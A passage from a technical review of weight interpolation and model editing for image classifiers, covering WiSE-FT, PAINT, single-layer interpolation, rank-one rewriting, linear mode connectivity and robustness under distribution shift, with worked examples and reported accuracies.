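| FMoW (worst region) | 23.8% | 46.0% | 49.5% |
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 15.5% | 39.9% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9% | 86.5% | 95.5% |
| YTBB-Robust | 95.8% | 66.5% | 89.7% |

The blend is 1.7 to 23.2 points more accurate than the edited model. The largest gain is on the video set YTBB-Robust, where fine-tuning had lowered accuracy by 29.3 points. The blend recovered about four fifths of that loss, which left it 6.1 points below the original model. On FMoW and iWildCam, the original model is so weak that beating it means little, and the edited model is the useful baseline.

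All eleven shifts are natural ones. They don't show how the same blend would handle noise or blur.

### Sensitivity to the learning rate

An edited model's accuracy on ImageNet can be a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 for ten passes at two learning rates, 0.00003 and 0.000003. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under shift, so someone who picks the learning rate by accuracy on ImageNet's validation images could easily pick the less robust model. As the learning rate increased from 0.0000001 to 0.00003, ImageNet accuracy rose by 5 points while accuracy under shift fell by 8.

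Blending removes most of this risk. Even with the highest of these learning rates, the blends matched or beat models trained with other learning rates, for less time, or with a penalty on distance from the original weights. In the PAINT experiments, by contrast, the best of these alternatives did about as well as blending.

The only alternative that performed about as well as WiSE-FT, an exponential moving average, also averages weights. After each training step t, it updates a running average μ by μ_t = βμ_{t−1} + (1 − β)θ_t, where β is slightly below 1 and θ_t is the weights at step t. If the average starts at the original weights, they still make up a share β^T of it after T steps. The result is a WiSE-FT blend with α = 1 − β^T, except that an average over the training run replaces the final weights.

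Blending can also raise accuracy on the fine-tuning task itself. On seven datasets, Wortsman and colleagues found that the α = 0.5 blend beat the fine-tuned model by 0.6 to 2.8 points on ordinary test images. But on three of the same datasets (cars, textures and places), PAINT's ViT-L/14 blends at α = 0.5 scored 1.2 to 4.6 points below the fine-tuned models. PAINT's fine-tuned models were more accurate to begin with, scoring 92.8% on cars against 91.6% for WiSE-FT's, even though the WiSE-FT model takes larger images. Part of WiSE-FT's gain over the fine-tuned model may therefore come from correcting fine-tuning that went too far.

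*Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) provides similar evidence with a fine-tuning method that aims to preserve robustness during training. Blending its fine-tuned model with the original added only 0.1 points on ImageNet and 0.3 on the shifted sets, because blending has less to restore when fine-tuning reduces robustness less.

### When averaging weights means averaging outputs

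Averaging the outputs of several classifiers is an old way to improve accuracy. If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, blending the weights does exactly this. Both models then compute the same image vector g(x), and their last layers W_0 and W_1 turn it into class scores. The blend computes

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W_0 + αW_1] = (1 − α) g(x)ᵀW_0 + α g(x)ᵀW_1,

so every class gets the weighted average of its two scores.

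Wortsman and colleagues also tested this case. Fine-tuning only the last layer of ViT-L/14@336px gave 85.2% on ImageNet and 72.6% on the shifted sets, while the blend at α = 0.5 scored 83.7% and 75.9%. The blend loses 1.5 points on ImageNet compared with the fine-tuned model, but on the shifted sets it again beats both that model and the original (73.4%), so averaging outputs is enough to produce the effect.

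There is also a guarantee for the last layer. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is a convex function of the scores, which means that its value at an average of two sets of scores is never higher than the average of its two values. Hence

loss(θ_α) ≤ (1 − α) loss(θ0) + α loss(θ1)

on any set of labelled images, whether clean or corrupted. The guarantee covers the loss and not the accuracy, and it allows the blend to be worse than the better of the two models.

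Now suppose the edit changes one layer *l* somewhere inside the network, from W to W′, with all other layers frozen. The layers before it are identical in the two models, so layer *l* receives the same vector h in both. In the blend, it computes

[(1 − α)W + αW′]h = (1 − α)Wh + αW′h.

This vector, the layer's pre-activation, is exactly the average of the two models' pre-activations. But the non-linear function σ and the later layers then break this equality. A common choice of σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If one entry of the pre-activation is −2 in the original model and 2 in the edited one, ReLU outputs 0 and 2, which average to 1. In the blend at α = 0.5, the entry is 0, so ReLU outputs 0. When the two entries have the same sign, ReLU preserves the average. A small edit flips few signs, so a single-layer blend should stay close to the average of the two models'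 outputs.

Changing several layers adds another kind of error, because the network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next. The smallest example is a "network" with two weights a and b, whose output is their product. The original model has weights (1, 1) and output 1, and the edited model has weights (2, 3) and output 6. The average output is 3.5. The midpoint between the weights is (1.5, 2), and its output is 3. In general,

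a_α b_α = (1 − α)a_0b_0 + αa_1b_1 − α(1 − α)(a_1 − a_0)(b_1 − b_0).

The last term is the error. It contains the product of the two changes, so it is zero if only one weight changes, and a hundred times smaller if both changes are ten times smaller. Between (1, 1) and (1.1, 1.2), for example, the midpoint gives 1.155 and the average output is 1.16, a difference of 0.005.

Wortsman and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose that, along the line from θ0 to θ1, the network's output changes in proportion to the change in weights, f(θ) = f(θ0) + ∇f(θ0)ᵀ(θ − θ0). Then

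f(θ_α) = f(θ0) + α∇f(θ0)ᵀ(θ1 − θ0) = (1 − α)f(θ0) + αf(θ1),

and the blend is again an output average. Real fine-tuning comes close to this condition if it moves the weights only a little, and Ilharco and colleagues measured an angle of about one degree between CLIP's weights before and after PAINT's fine-tuning. The condition does not hold exactly, because weight blends and output averages did differ in the WiSE-FT experiments. The output average also costs twice as much to run, since both networks have to process every image.

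### Linear mode connectivity and the shared starting point

For two arbitrary networks, weight averaging fails completely. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured the failure as an error barrier. This is the highest error on the line between two sets of weights θ_A and θ_B, minus the average error of its ends:

barrier = max_α Err((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) − ½[Err(θ_A) + Err(θ_B)].

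Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. In practice, the threshold was 2 percentage points.

Frankle and colleagues made two copies of a randomly initialised network and trained each on the same images, but in a different random order and with different random crops and flips. Both copies learned the task, but for all but the smallest network, error along the straight line between their weights rose to the level of random guessing. They then tried training a single network partway before copying it. ResNet-20, a small network for CIFAR-10, had to complete only 3% of its training before the line between the trained copies no longer showed this rise in error, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet needed about 20%. The copies' shorter remaining training doesn't explain this, because the result for the CIFAR-10 networks was the same when each copy trained for the full length.

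One reason independently trained networks don't blend is that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If neuron 1 responds to edges and neuron 2 to colours in one network, and the roles are reversed in the other, averaging the weights gives two neurons that each respond partly to edges and partly to colours. In copies of a partly trained network, corresponding neurons already have the same roles.

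Pretraining provides such a common start. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it twice on the same new task, such as classifying drawings or chest X-rays. They found no barrier between the two fine-tuned networks, but they did find one between networks trained from scratch, even when those started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned networks also made similar mistakes, and their weights were much closer together. On one set of photographs, the distance between two fine-tuned networks was 193, compared with 815 for two trained from scratch. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning stays in one "basin", a convex region of weights with nearly constant low loss.

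Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are not always linearly connected. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), language models fine-tuned this way ended up in a small number of separate basins, and a model's basin could indicate how it would generalise to text from other domains.

WiSE-FT differs from these experiments because it connects a network with its own starting point. The two ends can have very different accuracies, so a flat line is not the right comparison. Wortsman and colleagues make two observations instead. For ImageNet and each of the five shifts, they found that

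Acc(θ_α) ≥ (1 − α) Acc(θ0) + α Acc(θ1) for every α tested.

The right-hand side is the accuracy of picking a model at random for each image, using the edited model with probability α and the original otherwise. At α = 0.5 this would give 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% under shift, compared with the blend's 86.8% and 76.9%. The other observation is that, on each of these test sets, the blend at some α is at least as accurate as the better endpoint.

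Linear mode connectivity makes the coin-toss result less surprising, because it means accuracy doesn't collapse along the line between the two models' weights. But it doesn't explain why a blend of the two should do better than either model.

### Monotone linear interpolation

Researchers had already studied the line from a network's starting weights to its trained weights, though usually with random starting weights. The training loss typically falls all the way along this line. Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, call this the monotonic linear interpolation property, meaning that for any α_1 < α_2, the loss at α_2 is no higher than at α_1. This property is distinct from linear mode connectivity. In one of their experiments, the loss never rose along the line from any random start to any trained network, but there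 were barriers between the trained networks.

When only the last layer changes, the loss is a convex function of α, which explains the property. If training has reached the minimum, the lowest point on the line is at α = 1. A convex function that starts to rise can't fall again, so the loss must fall or stay level all the way to α = 1. This argument applies only to the training images. On shifted images the loss is still convex in α, but its lowest point can be anywhere, including between the two models.

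For deeper edits, Lucas and colleagues study how the network's output moves as α goes from 0 to 1. They prove that a squared-error loss falls all the way if the output's path turns by less than 90 degrees in total. Real networks often exceeded this limit and their loss still fell all the way, but the more their paths turned, the larger the bumps in the loss tended to be.

The known failures occur when training moves the weights far. High learning rates made them common, as did batch normalisation (which rescales a layer's values using averages over many images) and adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Among small classifiers trained with plain gradient descent and batch normalisation, none of the lines had a bump at learning rates up to 0.1, but all did at 3.0. With Adam and batch normalisation, 17% had one at a learning rate of 0.001 and all did at 0.03. These networks had still learned their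 tasks well, so good accuracy at α = 1 does not show that the line leading to it has no bump.

CLIP's fine-tuning uses a relative of Adam, but it uses very low learning rates and starts from weights that are already good, so one would expect a smooth line. Batch normalisation may partly explain why Ilharco and colleagues found CLIP's ResNets, which use it, harder to patch than its vision transformers, which don't. *Losing the name before the box* (2026), a study of blending in an object detector, found on one dataset that restoring the original model's normalisation statistics accounted for more of the recovery than restoring its weights.

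Brown and colleagues describe their own blends, including those of a single layer, as new cases of monotone linear interpolation. That description fits accuracy on the task the edit trains, but not WiSE-FT's results under shift, where average accuracy rises from 73.3% at α = 0 to 77.4% at α = 0.35 and then falls to 68.6% at α = 1. A smooth line makes such a peak possible, but its cause must lie in what the two models have learned.

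### Different errors and different confidence

Averaging two classifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues checked whether the original and edited models do so when only the last layer is edited, which makes each model's contribution to the blend easy to separate. They counted the images that only one of the two models classified correctly. There were more such images for the original and edited models than for two last layers fine-tuned on different halves of ImageNet.

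The average must also favour the model that is right. With α = 0.5 and two candidate classes, the blend gives the answer of the model with the larger margin, which is the gap between its scores for the two classes. Suppose the original model scores a picture 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and the edited model scores it 2 and 3. The averages are 3.5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", so the blend answers "cat".

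On ImageNet, the edited model had larger margins on average and won more of the disagreements. Under distribution shift, the original model had larger margins, and it won more of the disagreements on four of the five test sets. The exception was ImageNet-V2, the test set most like ImageNet. Each model therefore tends to prevail on the kind of image it classifies better, even though the blend receives no label for the kind of image.

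This explanation doesn't require the two models to share any weights. Wortsman and colleagues tested this by averaging the outputs of the original CLIP with those of an EfficientNet-B6, a convolutional network trained separately. The EfficientNet scored 86.5% on ImageNet and 62.3% under shift. At α = 0.5 the pair scored 86.2% and 75.9%, which under shift is 13.6 points above the EfficientNet and 2.5 points above CLIP. The models therefore don't need a common starting point for the combination to be more accurate, only for it to fit into a single network.

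### Images that both models get wrong

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, found that WiSE-FT correctly classifies a substantial number of images that both the original and the edited model get wrong, which it couldn't do by choosing between their answers. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, these images outnumber the blend's net gain in correctly classified images over the better model, so the blend must also misclassify some images that the better model gets right.

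Their explanation involves *spurious features*, which go with a class in the training images but not reliably elsewhere. Suppose that in training all dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. One model learns to use the animal's shape and the background, and another learns shape and fur. Both now see a brown dog on grass. Their scores for dog, cow and camel are:

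| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model that uses the fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The background misleads one model and the fur misleads the other, but their wrong answers differ and the right answer gets support from both.

Lin and colleagues turn this into a theory with three classes, where a shift has probability p of replacing each spurious feature with that of a random class. A model with two reliable features and three spurious ones gives a particular wrong answer when all three spurious features point to it, which happens with probability (p/3)³. If a second model has learned different features, the average of the two has four reliable features and six spurious ones. By their count, it gives that wrong answer only when at least five of the six spurious features point to it. For p = 0.9, the probability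 falls from 2.7% to about 1.1%. So a model can become more robust by relying on more spurious features, as long as they are different ones. Much earlier work had tried to remove such features.

The theory also suggests why blending weights can work better under shift than averaging outputs, as several groups had reported. In the model, one weight selects a feature and another scores it, so a feature's influence is the product of two weights, as in the two-weight network above. A feature that both models have learned has weights (1, 1) in each, so its influence in the blend is 1. A feature that only one has learned has weights (1, 1) in that model and (0, 0) in the other. At the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), its influence is 0.25, whereas averaging the outputs gives 0.5. Blending weights therefore favours shared features more strongly, which helps if they are more reliable.

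To test the theory, Lin and colleagues built a version of MNIST in which each digit comes with 32 coloured patches that predict the label in training but mostly fail to in testing. At one strength of shift, two networks scored 48.6% and 49.3%, and the average of their outputs scored 55.3%. With one patch instead of 32, both networks learned the same spurious feature and averaging barely helped. The experiment supports the part of the theory about diverse features, but it doesn't test the part about weights because it averaged the networks' outputs.

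Each model tends to be confident where it is strong when only the last layer is edited, but fine-tuning the whole network can upset this pattern. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuning all of CLIP ViT-B/16 makes the edited model far too confident under shift. On ImageNet-A it is right 37% of the time, with an average confidence above 70%. An overconfident model has too much influence on the blend, so they fine-tuned with softer labels and with mixtures of pairs of images, both of which discourage high confidence. The blend's average accuracy under shift rose from 63.0% to 64.9% (the original model has 58.1%), and its ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. The new training also improved the edited model itself, which could account for the gain. But dividing the earlier edited model's weights by a constant, which makes its outputs less extreme, improved the blend almost as much.

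### What remains unexplained

None of this explains why accuracy stays high along the line between two large networks. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, wrote that they knew of no theoretical explanation for linear mode connectivity. But they found that whenever two networks were linearly connected, the output of nearly every layer in the blend pointed in almost the same direction as the average of the two networks' outputs at that layer.

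They traced this to two conditions. The first is that ReLU roughly preserves averages, which it fails to do in the example with −2 and 2. The second, which they call commutativity, means in effect that the kind of error term seen in the two-weight product is negligible. An edit to a single layer meets the second condition exactly, since at every layer either the weights or the inputs are the same in both models. Zhou and colleagues confirmed both conditions by measurement in two kinds of pairs: copies of one network that split early in training, and separately trained networks whose neurons they had reordered to match. They did not test an edited model against its original. It is still not known why training produces networks that meet these conditions.

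Their result also does little to explain gains in accuracy. If the layer outputs average exactly and each model has an error rate of at most ε, the blend's error rate is at most 2ε, because the blend is right wherever both models are. On ImageNet-A, the edited CLIP is wrong on 34.6% of the images, so the bound is 69.2%, far above the blend's actual error rate of 20.1%.

Neyshabur and colleagues conjectured that a blend lies nearer the centre of the basin, where networks may generalise better. *Losing the name before the box* conjectures that the shape of the accuracy curve depends on how far fine-tuning has travelled within the basin. Some gains appear even without a pretrained model. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) blended separately trained networks after reordering their neurons to match. Test accuracy rose slightly near each end of the line before dropping towards the middle,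 and their control experiments ruled out a simple regularisation effect.

On the account based on different errors, a blend should beat the original model only if the edited model has learned something about the test images that the original had not. Fine-tuning on ImageNet teaches a model a great deal about ImageNet's classes, including how they look in sketches, while fine-tuning on traffic signs or handwritten digits teaches it almost nothing about those classes. This fits PAINT's results, where the ViT-L/14 blends barely beat the original model on ImageNet, if at all. After edits of that kind, one should expect at most that the blend loses little accuracy under shift.

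## Editing one layer and blending it: single-layer interpolation

PAINT and WiSE-FT let fine-tuning change every layer of the image encoder. Many model-editing methods change only one layer, in the hope that a smaller change has fewer side effects. Brown and colleagues tested this on corrupted images in *Edit at your own risk*, originally titled *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*. They also combined one-layer fine-tuning with blending, which they called single-layer interpolation (1-LI).

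### The algorithm

To patch a classifier with 1-LI, the user

1. chooses a layer *l*, whose original weights are W_l;
2. freezes all the other layers and fine-tunes layer *l* on labelled images of the new task, which gives new weights W_l′;
3. replaces the layer's weights with (1 − α)W_l + αW_l′ and tests the network at several values of α.

Blending the whole network in step 3 would give the same model, because the frozen weights are identical in both models and blending leaves them unchanged. Before the non-linear function σ is applied, the blended layer's output is exactly the average of that layer's outputs in the two models, as derived above.

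Single-layer interpolation (1-LI) differs from PAINT only in that fine-tuning changes one layer. For their CLIP experiments, Brown and colleagues adapted PAINT's code and default training settings. 1-LI's small patches are a practical advantage because storing patches for ten tasks takes one full network and ten single layers, whereas PAINT would need ten full networks in addition to the original.

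### Output collision and low-rank edits

Step 2 needs labelled images, but a pair of unlabelled pictures can be enough, as in the snowy-road edit. Let x be the ordinary photograph of a police van and x′ the same photograph with snow pasted over the road. Write f_≤l(x) for the output of layer *l* when the network processes x. If f_≤l(x′) = f_≤l(x), a condition called *output collision*, the later layers receive the same input for both pictures, so the network must classify them the same way. Training can only approximate this equality, by minimising the mean squared difference between the two outputs. The method needs no label, but if the original model misclassifies x, a perfect collision gives x′ the same wrong label.

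Brown and colleagues compared several methods that use one of these two training goals. L is the number of layers.

| Method | Weights changed | Training goal |
|---|---|---|
| Local tuning for output collision | W_l | same output for x′ as for x |
| Global tuning for output collision | W_1, …, W_l | same output for x′ as for x |
| Rewriting | W_l, by adding UVᵀ with V computed in advance | same output for x′ as for x |
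| Direct low-rank editing | W_l, by adding UVᵀ with U and V both trained | same output for x′ as for x |
| Local fine-tuning (used in 1-LI) | W_l | correct label |
| Global fine-tuning from layer *l* | W_l, …, W_L | correct label |
| Full fine-tuning (used in PAINT) | all | correct label |

Rewriting is the method of Santurkar and colleagues, and direct low-rank editing is new in the study by Brown and colleagues. Both add a low-rank matrix UVᵀ to the layer's weights. In the simplest case, rank one, U and V are single columns u and v, and the edited layer computes

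(W + uvᵀ)h = Wh + (v·h)u.

For every input h, a rank-one edit adds a multiple of the same vector u to the layer's output, and the multiple is the dot product of h with a second vector v. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, but 8,192 numbers are enough to specify the edit.

A good v has a large product with k\*, the layer's input at the snowy patch, and small products with the layer's inputs from other pictures. Let C = Σkkᵀ, where the sum runs over many of these other inputs k. The edit's total squared change to the layer's outputs for these inputs is |u|²vᵀCv. For a fixed v·k\*, this total is smallest when v is proportional to C⁻¹k\*. Rewriting computes this direction in advance, fixes v to it, and trains only u. In practice, a snowy road covers many positions in the picture, so rewriting replaces k\* with the main direction of the inputs at those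 positions. Direct low-rank editing skips the calculation of C and trains u and v together, so apart from the low rank, its training goal includes no protection for other inputs.

Because the simpler method was competitive with rewriting, Brown and colleagues concluded that much of rewriting's success comes from the low rank alone. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier found that rewriting corrected significantly fewer errors without the rank restriction, which suggests that an unrestricted layer overfits the few example pictures.

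### Two penalties with different baselines

For most of their comparisons, Brown and colleagues used 136 synthetic editing tasks built from Santurkar and colleagues' materials. Each task combines one of 17 concepts, such as "road" or "tree", with one of eight styles, such as snow or graffiti. A segmentation network marked the concept in ImageNet pictures, and a style-transfer network repainted the marked region. The original picture is x and the repainted one is x′. The edited networks include VGG16 and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet.

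Two penalties measure robustness. The original-task penalty, defined earlier, compares the edited model with the original on shifted images of the original task. The *editing-task penalty* is the edited model's accuracy on corrupted images of the editing task minus its accuracy on the uncorrupted ones. For the snow edit with blur as the corruption, the original-task penalty uses blurred pictures from all ImageNet classes, and the editing-task penalty uses blurred pictures of vehicles in snow.

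Brown and colleagues found negative penalties for every editing method they tested, and conclude that edited models tend to be less robust. The original-task penalty supports this directly, because its baseline is the unedited model. But the editing-task penalty compares the edited model's accuracy on two sets of images, and almost any classifier does worse on corrupted images. Suppose an edit raises accuracy on vehicles in snow from 60% to 80%, and on blurred pictures of them from 45% to 62%. The penalty is 62 − 80 = −18 points, even though the edit raised accuracy on the blurred pictures by 17 points. A negative editing-task penalty therefore shows only that part of the edit's benefit may be missing on corrupted images, not that the edit did any harm there.

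The size of the penalty can still help compare methods. For both VGG16 and the vision transformer, the editing-task penalty was smaller for rewriting than for global tuning for output collision, and larger than both for global fine-tuning from layer *l*. Full fine-tuning showed no common trend across the two networks.

On corrupted ImageNet, Brown and colleagues compared rewriting with local tuning for output collision in VGG16. Both methods lost accuracy relative to the unedited network, but rewriting lost less at all five severities. The comparison is fairly clean because both methods change a single layer with the same training goal and differ mainly in the form of the update. However, the results are averages over concepts, styles, edited layers and types of corruption, so local tuning could lose less accuracy for a particular layer.

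Brown and colleagues conclude that edits with fewer effective parameters generally preserve more of the original model's robustness. Direct low-rank editing does not fit this pattern well, because it is as restricted as rewriting but had poor editing-task penalties in both networks. The choice of v may therefore matter in addition to the number of parameters.

A restricted edit may also lose less accuracy on the original task simply because it improves accuracy on the new task less. An edit that changed nothing, for example, would lose none. To rule out this explanation, we would have to compare methods at the same accuracy on the new task, which blending makes possible.

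### Clean accuracy against accuracy on the new task

As α goes from 0 to 1, each layer's blends trace a curve of ImageNet accuracy against accuracy on the new task. When one layer's curve lies above another's, editing the layer with the higher curve reduces ImageNet accuracy less for the same accuracy on the new task.

Brown and colleagues drew such curves for VGG16 on vehicles in snow, with a separate curve for each edited layer, using both local tuning for output collision and direct rank-one editing. With both methods, ImageNet accuracy generally fell as accuracy on the snow pictures rose, and the curves were roughly concave, bulging above the straight line between their ends. As in WiSE-FT, the blends therefore did better than a random choice between the two models. The first gains on the new task also lowered ImageNet accuracy only a little, while the last ones lowered it more. Ilharco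 and colleagues had found this shape when blending whole networks, and Brown and colleagues extended the finding to one-layer and rank-one edits.

Small differences between these curves may be due to chance, because there are few photographs of vehicles in snow. Santurkar and colleagues found about 20 for each of six classes and nine for traffic lights. With roughly 130 photographs, one photograph changes the accuracy by about 0.8 points.

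Brown and colleagues tested CLIP ViT-L/14 on three of PAINT's patching tasks: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and KITTI (distance to the nearest car). One-layer fine-tuning again gave roughly concave curves. On MNIST and SVHN, the curve for full fine-tuning lay above those for single layers, so PAINT offered the better trade-off. On KITTI, some of the later layers gave higher task accuracy than full fine-tuning at the same ImageNet accuracy. The best layer depended on the task, since on SVHN the later layers did worse than the earlier ones.

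PAINT's results help explain why editing a single layer could beat PAINT only on KITTI. On MNIST and SVHN, the PAINT blends at α = 0.5 were almost as accurate as the fine-tuned models and lost almost no accuracy on ImageNet, so a one-layer edit could hardly improve on them. On KITTI, the blend was about six points less accurate than the fine-tuned model, which left more room for improvement.

The KITTI result also needs some caution because the plot has one curve for full fine-tuning but one for every layer tested with the single-layer method. Even if all the methods were equally good, the best of several curves would tend to look better than a single curve. A user would have to pick the layer using one set of images and confirm the advantage on another.

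It is less clear why the best layer changes from task to task. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found across seven datasets that the best layers to fine-tune depend on how the new images differ from the old. For corrupted images, tuning only the first few layers worked best. Many of SVHN's house numbers are small, blurry crops, so they may also require changes in the early layers. Judging the distance to a car may instead require using features CLIP already computes in a new way, which changing a later layer could achieve. The curves don't directly support either explanation.

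Layers also seem to differ in how much they affect a blend of the whole network. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) measured the sharpness of blends of CLIP with its fine-tuned versions, meaning how steeply the loss rises after small changes to the weights. The whole network's sharpness was an unreliable guide to accuracy under distribution shift, but the sharpness of certain "straggler" layers correlated with that accuracy. Because this is only a correlation and comes from edits of the whole network, users of 1-LI can't rely on it to choose which layer to fine-tune.

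### Limits of the experiments

In the synthetic editing tasks, the training and test images overlap, because the training images come from ImageNet's validation set, as do those in ImageNet-C. Brown and colleagues report that an edited model had trained on an average of 0.215% of the validation images, or about 108 pictures. The highest share was 1.04%, or 520 pictures, for the concept "person". Even if training had changed the model's answer for all 520, its accuracy would have moved by only about one point. The overlap is also more likely to help an edited model than to harm it, so it can't easily explain the losses. The CLIP experiments don't have this problem, because their pictures of digits, house numbers and street scenes don't come from ImageNet.

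The code for rewriting also differed from the published method, which uses C = Σkkᵀ. The code first subtracted the mean input from every k, which turns C into a covariance matrix. With that matrix, v minimises the variation in the edit's effect on other inputs, but not a constant shift in the layer's output. Brown and colleagues expect the difference to be small because a normalisation layer precedes each edited layer, directly or within about three layers, and limits the size of the means. But the means need not be close to zero, since a ReLU between the two layers removes negative values. If the discrepancy matters, it probably made rewriting look worse than it is, so correcting it would strengthen the finding that rewriting loses less than local tuning.

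The learning rates are a more serious concern, because those that worked ranged from 0.00001, for some later layers under fine-tuning with labels, to 100, for some low-rank edits. Brown and colleagues therefore searched a different range for each model and method. They allowed up to 10,000 passes through the training pictures and stopped a run early if its accuracy on held-out pictures from the editing task fell below half its best value. For rewriting and direct low-rank editing, they also repeated each edit about ten times from different random starts. From all these runs, they kept the weights with the highest accuracy on the held-out pictures.

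This procedure is based on success on the new task and doesn't account for effects on other images. The WiSE-FT experiments showed that the learning rate can change accuracy under shift even when clean accuracy hardly changes. Some of the differences between editing methods could therefore come from their learning rates, especially since the search ranges differed.

The CLIP comparison used PAINT's default settings, which Ilharco and colleagues chose for fine-tuning the whole encoder. A single layer may need a higher learning rate or more steps to learn the same task. Tuning the settings for each layer may therefore shrink the advantage of full fine-tuning on MNIST and SVHN.

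It is also unknown whether a 1-LI edit trained on one class helps with other classes. Santurkar and colleagues trained edits on three pictures from one class, such as cars with wooden wheels, and tested them on other classes with the same change. Rewriting often reduced the errors on these classes by more than 20 percentage points, whereas local fine-tuning typically caused more errors than it corrected. In later layers of VGG16, rewriting corrected more errors and local fine-tuning seemed to do more harm to the other classes. Since 1-LI starts with local fine-tuning, it could have the same problem. Brown and colleagues' synthetic tasks didn't test this, because every class in the test pictures also appeared in the training pictures. They name it as an open question for both 1-LI and direct low-rank editing.

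The study also did not cover language models, where editing is more common, but later work on them suggests a similar effect. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) cites several studies in which edits significantly harmed a language model's performance on other tasks.

### Later work on vision transformers

The closest follow-up on image classifiers is *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* by Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), who edited an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 to correct one misclassified picture at a time. Each of the model's 12 blocks has an attention layer, which combines information from different image tiles, and a feedforward network, which processes each tile separately. To find where to edit, they fine-tuned either the feedforward networks or the attention layers in three neighbouring blocks at a time, using 100 photographs of volleyball that the model had labelled as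 basketball.

Each edit was scored on *generalisation*, the accuracy on other pictures with the same kind of error, and *locality*, the accuracy on unrelated pictures. Editing the feedforward networks of blocks 8 to 10 gave the best balance, while editing attention layers lowered locality. This is consistent with Brown and colleagues' finding that the position of an edit matters, and it shows that the type of layer matters too. But the search used only one kind of error, and the best layers for CLIP varied between tasks, so blocks 8 to 10 may not be the best choice for other edits.

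Yang and colleagues then trained a second network to select, for each misclassified image, which weights within those three blocks to change. The user sets how many it selects. Changing fewer weights improved locality but reduced generalisation, much as a smaller α preserves accuracy on the original task but lowers it on the new one. When the edit changed less than 1.65% of the model's weights, selecting the same number at random did significantly worse than the learned selection. Restricting an edit is therefore not enough, which may partly explain why direct low-rank editing did worse than rewriting on corrupted editing-task images.

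Low-rank edits were less successful in this setting. Yang and colleagues tested ROME, a method related to rewriting but designed for language models, and LoRA, which adds trainable low-rank matrices to attention layers. LoRA preserved accuracy on unrelated pictures, but neither method generalised well to similar errors. A user who checks only accuracy on unrelated pictures would miss this weakness.

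Yang and colleagues' locality test is stricter than ordinary clean accuracy. Most ImageNet validation pictures are easy, so a model can become noticeably worse without misclassifying them. To make small side effects visible, Yang and colleagues gathered 2,071 pictures from ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch on which the original model was close to changing its answer. A loss on these pictures therefore doesn't measure the loss on ImageNet-R as a whole. They did not include ImageNet-C or blend the edited weights with the original ones.

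Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, use the same pictures of vehicles in snow to edit CLIP's vision transformers. They compute how the encoder's average output for a class differs between snowy and ordinary pictures, then train the final feedforward network and its normalisation layer to remove that difference. A coefficient λ controls the strength of the edit, as α does, but it scales the training target rather than the trained weights.

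| Accuracy on vehicles in snow | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 55.2% | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning with labels | 55.8% | 55.8% | 75.3% |
| Matching outputs picture by picture | 72.0% | 73.9% | 74.6% |
| Kim and Do's edit | 72.7% | 76.2% | 78.3% |

All three edits used few pictures. Training on labels barely helped the two smaller models, while matching outputs raised accuracy by 14 to 21 points over the unedited model in all three models. This fits the earlier finding that matching outputs makes better use of a few examples than training on labels, and suggests that 1-LI might also work better with an output-matching edit when labelled pictures are scarce. The differences between the last two rows are small compared with the standard deviation across classes, which is about 16 to 24 points. The table also does not show how much the edits reduced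 accuracy on other images.

*X-Edit* (2026), a more recent method for medical vision transformers, tries to rule out side effects by limiting its updates to the null space of a set of anchor images. In the simplest case, the weight change Δ satisfies Δk = 0 for every input k that the layer receives from those images, so the layer's output for them stays exactly the same. Rewriting only keeps changes in output small on average. The guarantee doesn't extend to blurred or noisy versions of the anchor images, because they produce different inputs to the layer, and Δ can change its output for those inputs.

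*Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026), also from medical imaging, uses a more informative version of the editing-task penalty. It makes an edit with images from one acquisition setting and tests it on matching cases from another. It reports results separately for cases the original model got wrong and cases it got right, which distinguishes an edit that fails to carry over to the new setting from one that breaks correct answers there. The same test of the snow edit would use blurred pictures of vehicles in snow and count how many of the unedited VGG16's wrong answers the edit corrects and how many of its correct answers the edit makes wrong.

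## What happens to ImageNet-C accuracy as the mixing coefficient changes

Brown and colleagues also tested robustness across the full range of blends between the original and edited weights. They patched CLIP ViT-L/14 on MNIST, SVHN or KITTI and tested the blends on ImageNet-C at severity 3, the middle of the five levels. For each task they fine-tuned either the whole image encoder, as in PAINT, or one layer at a time, as in 1-LI.

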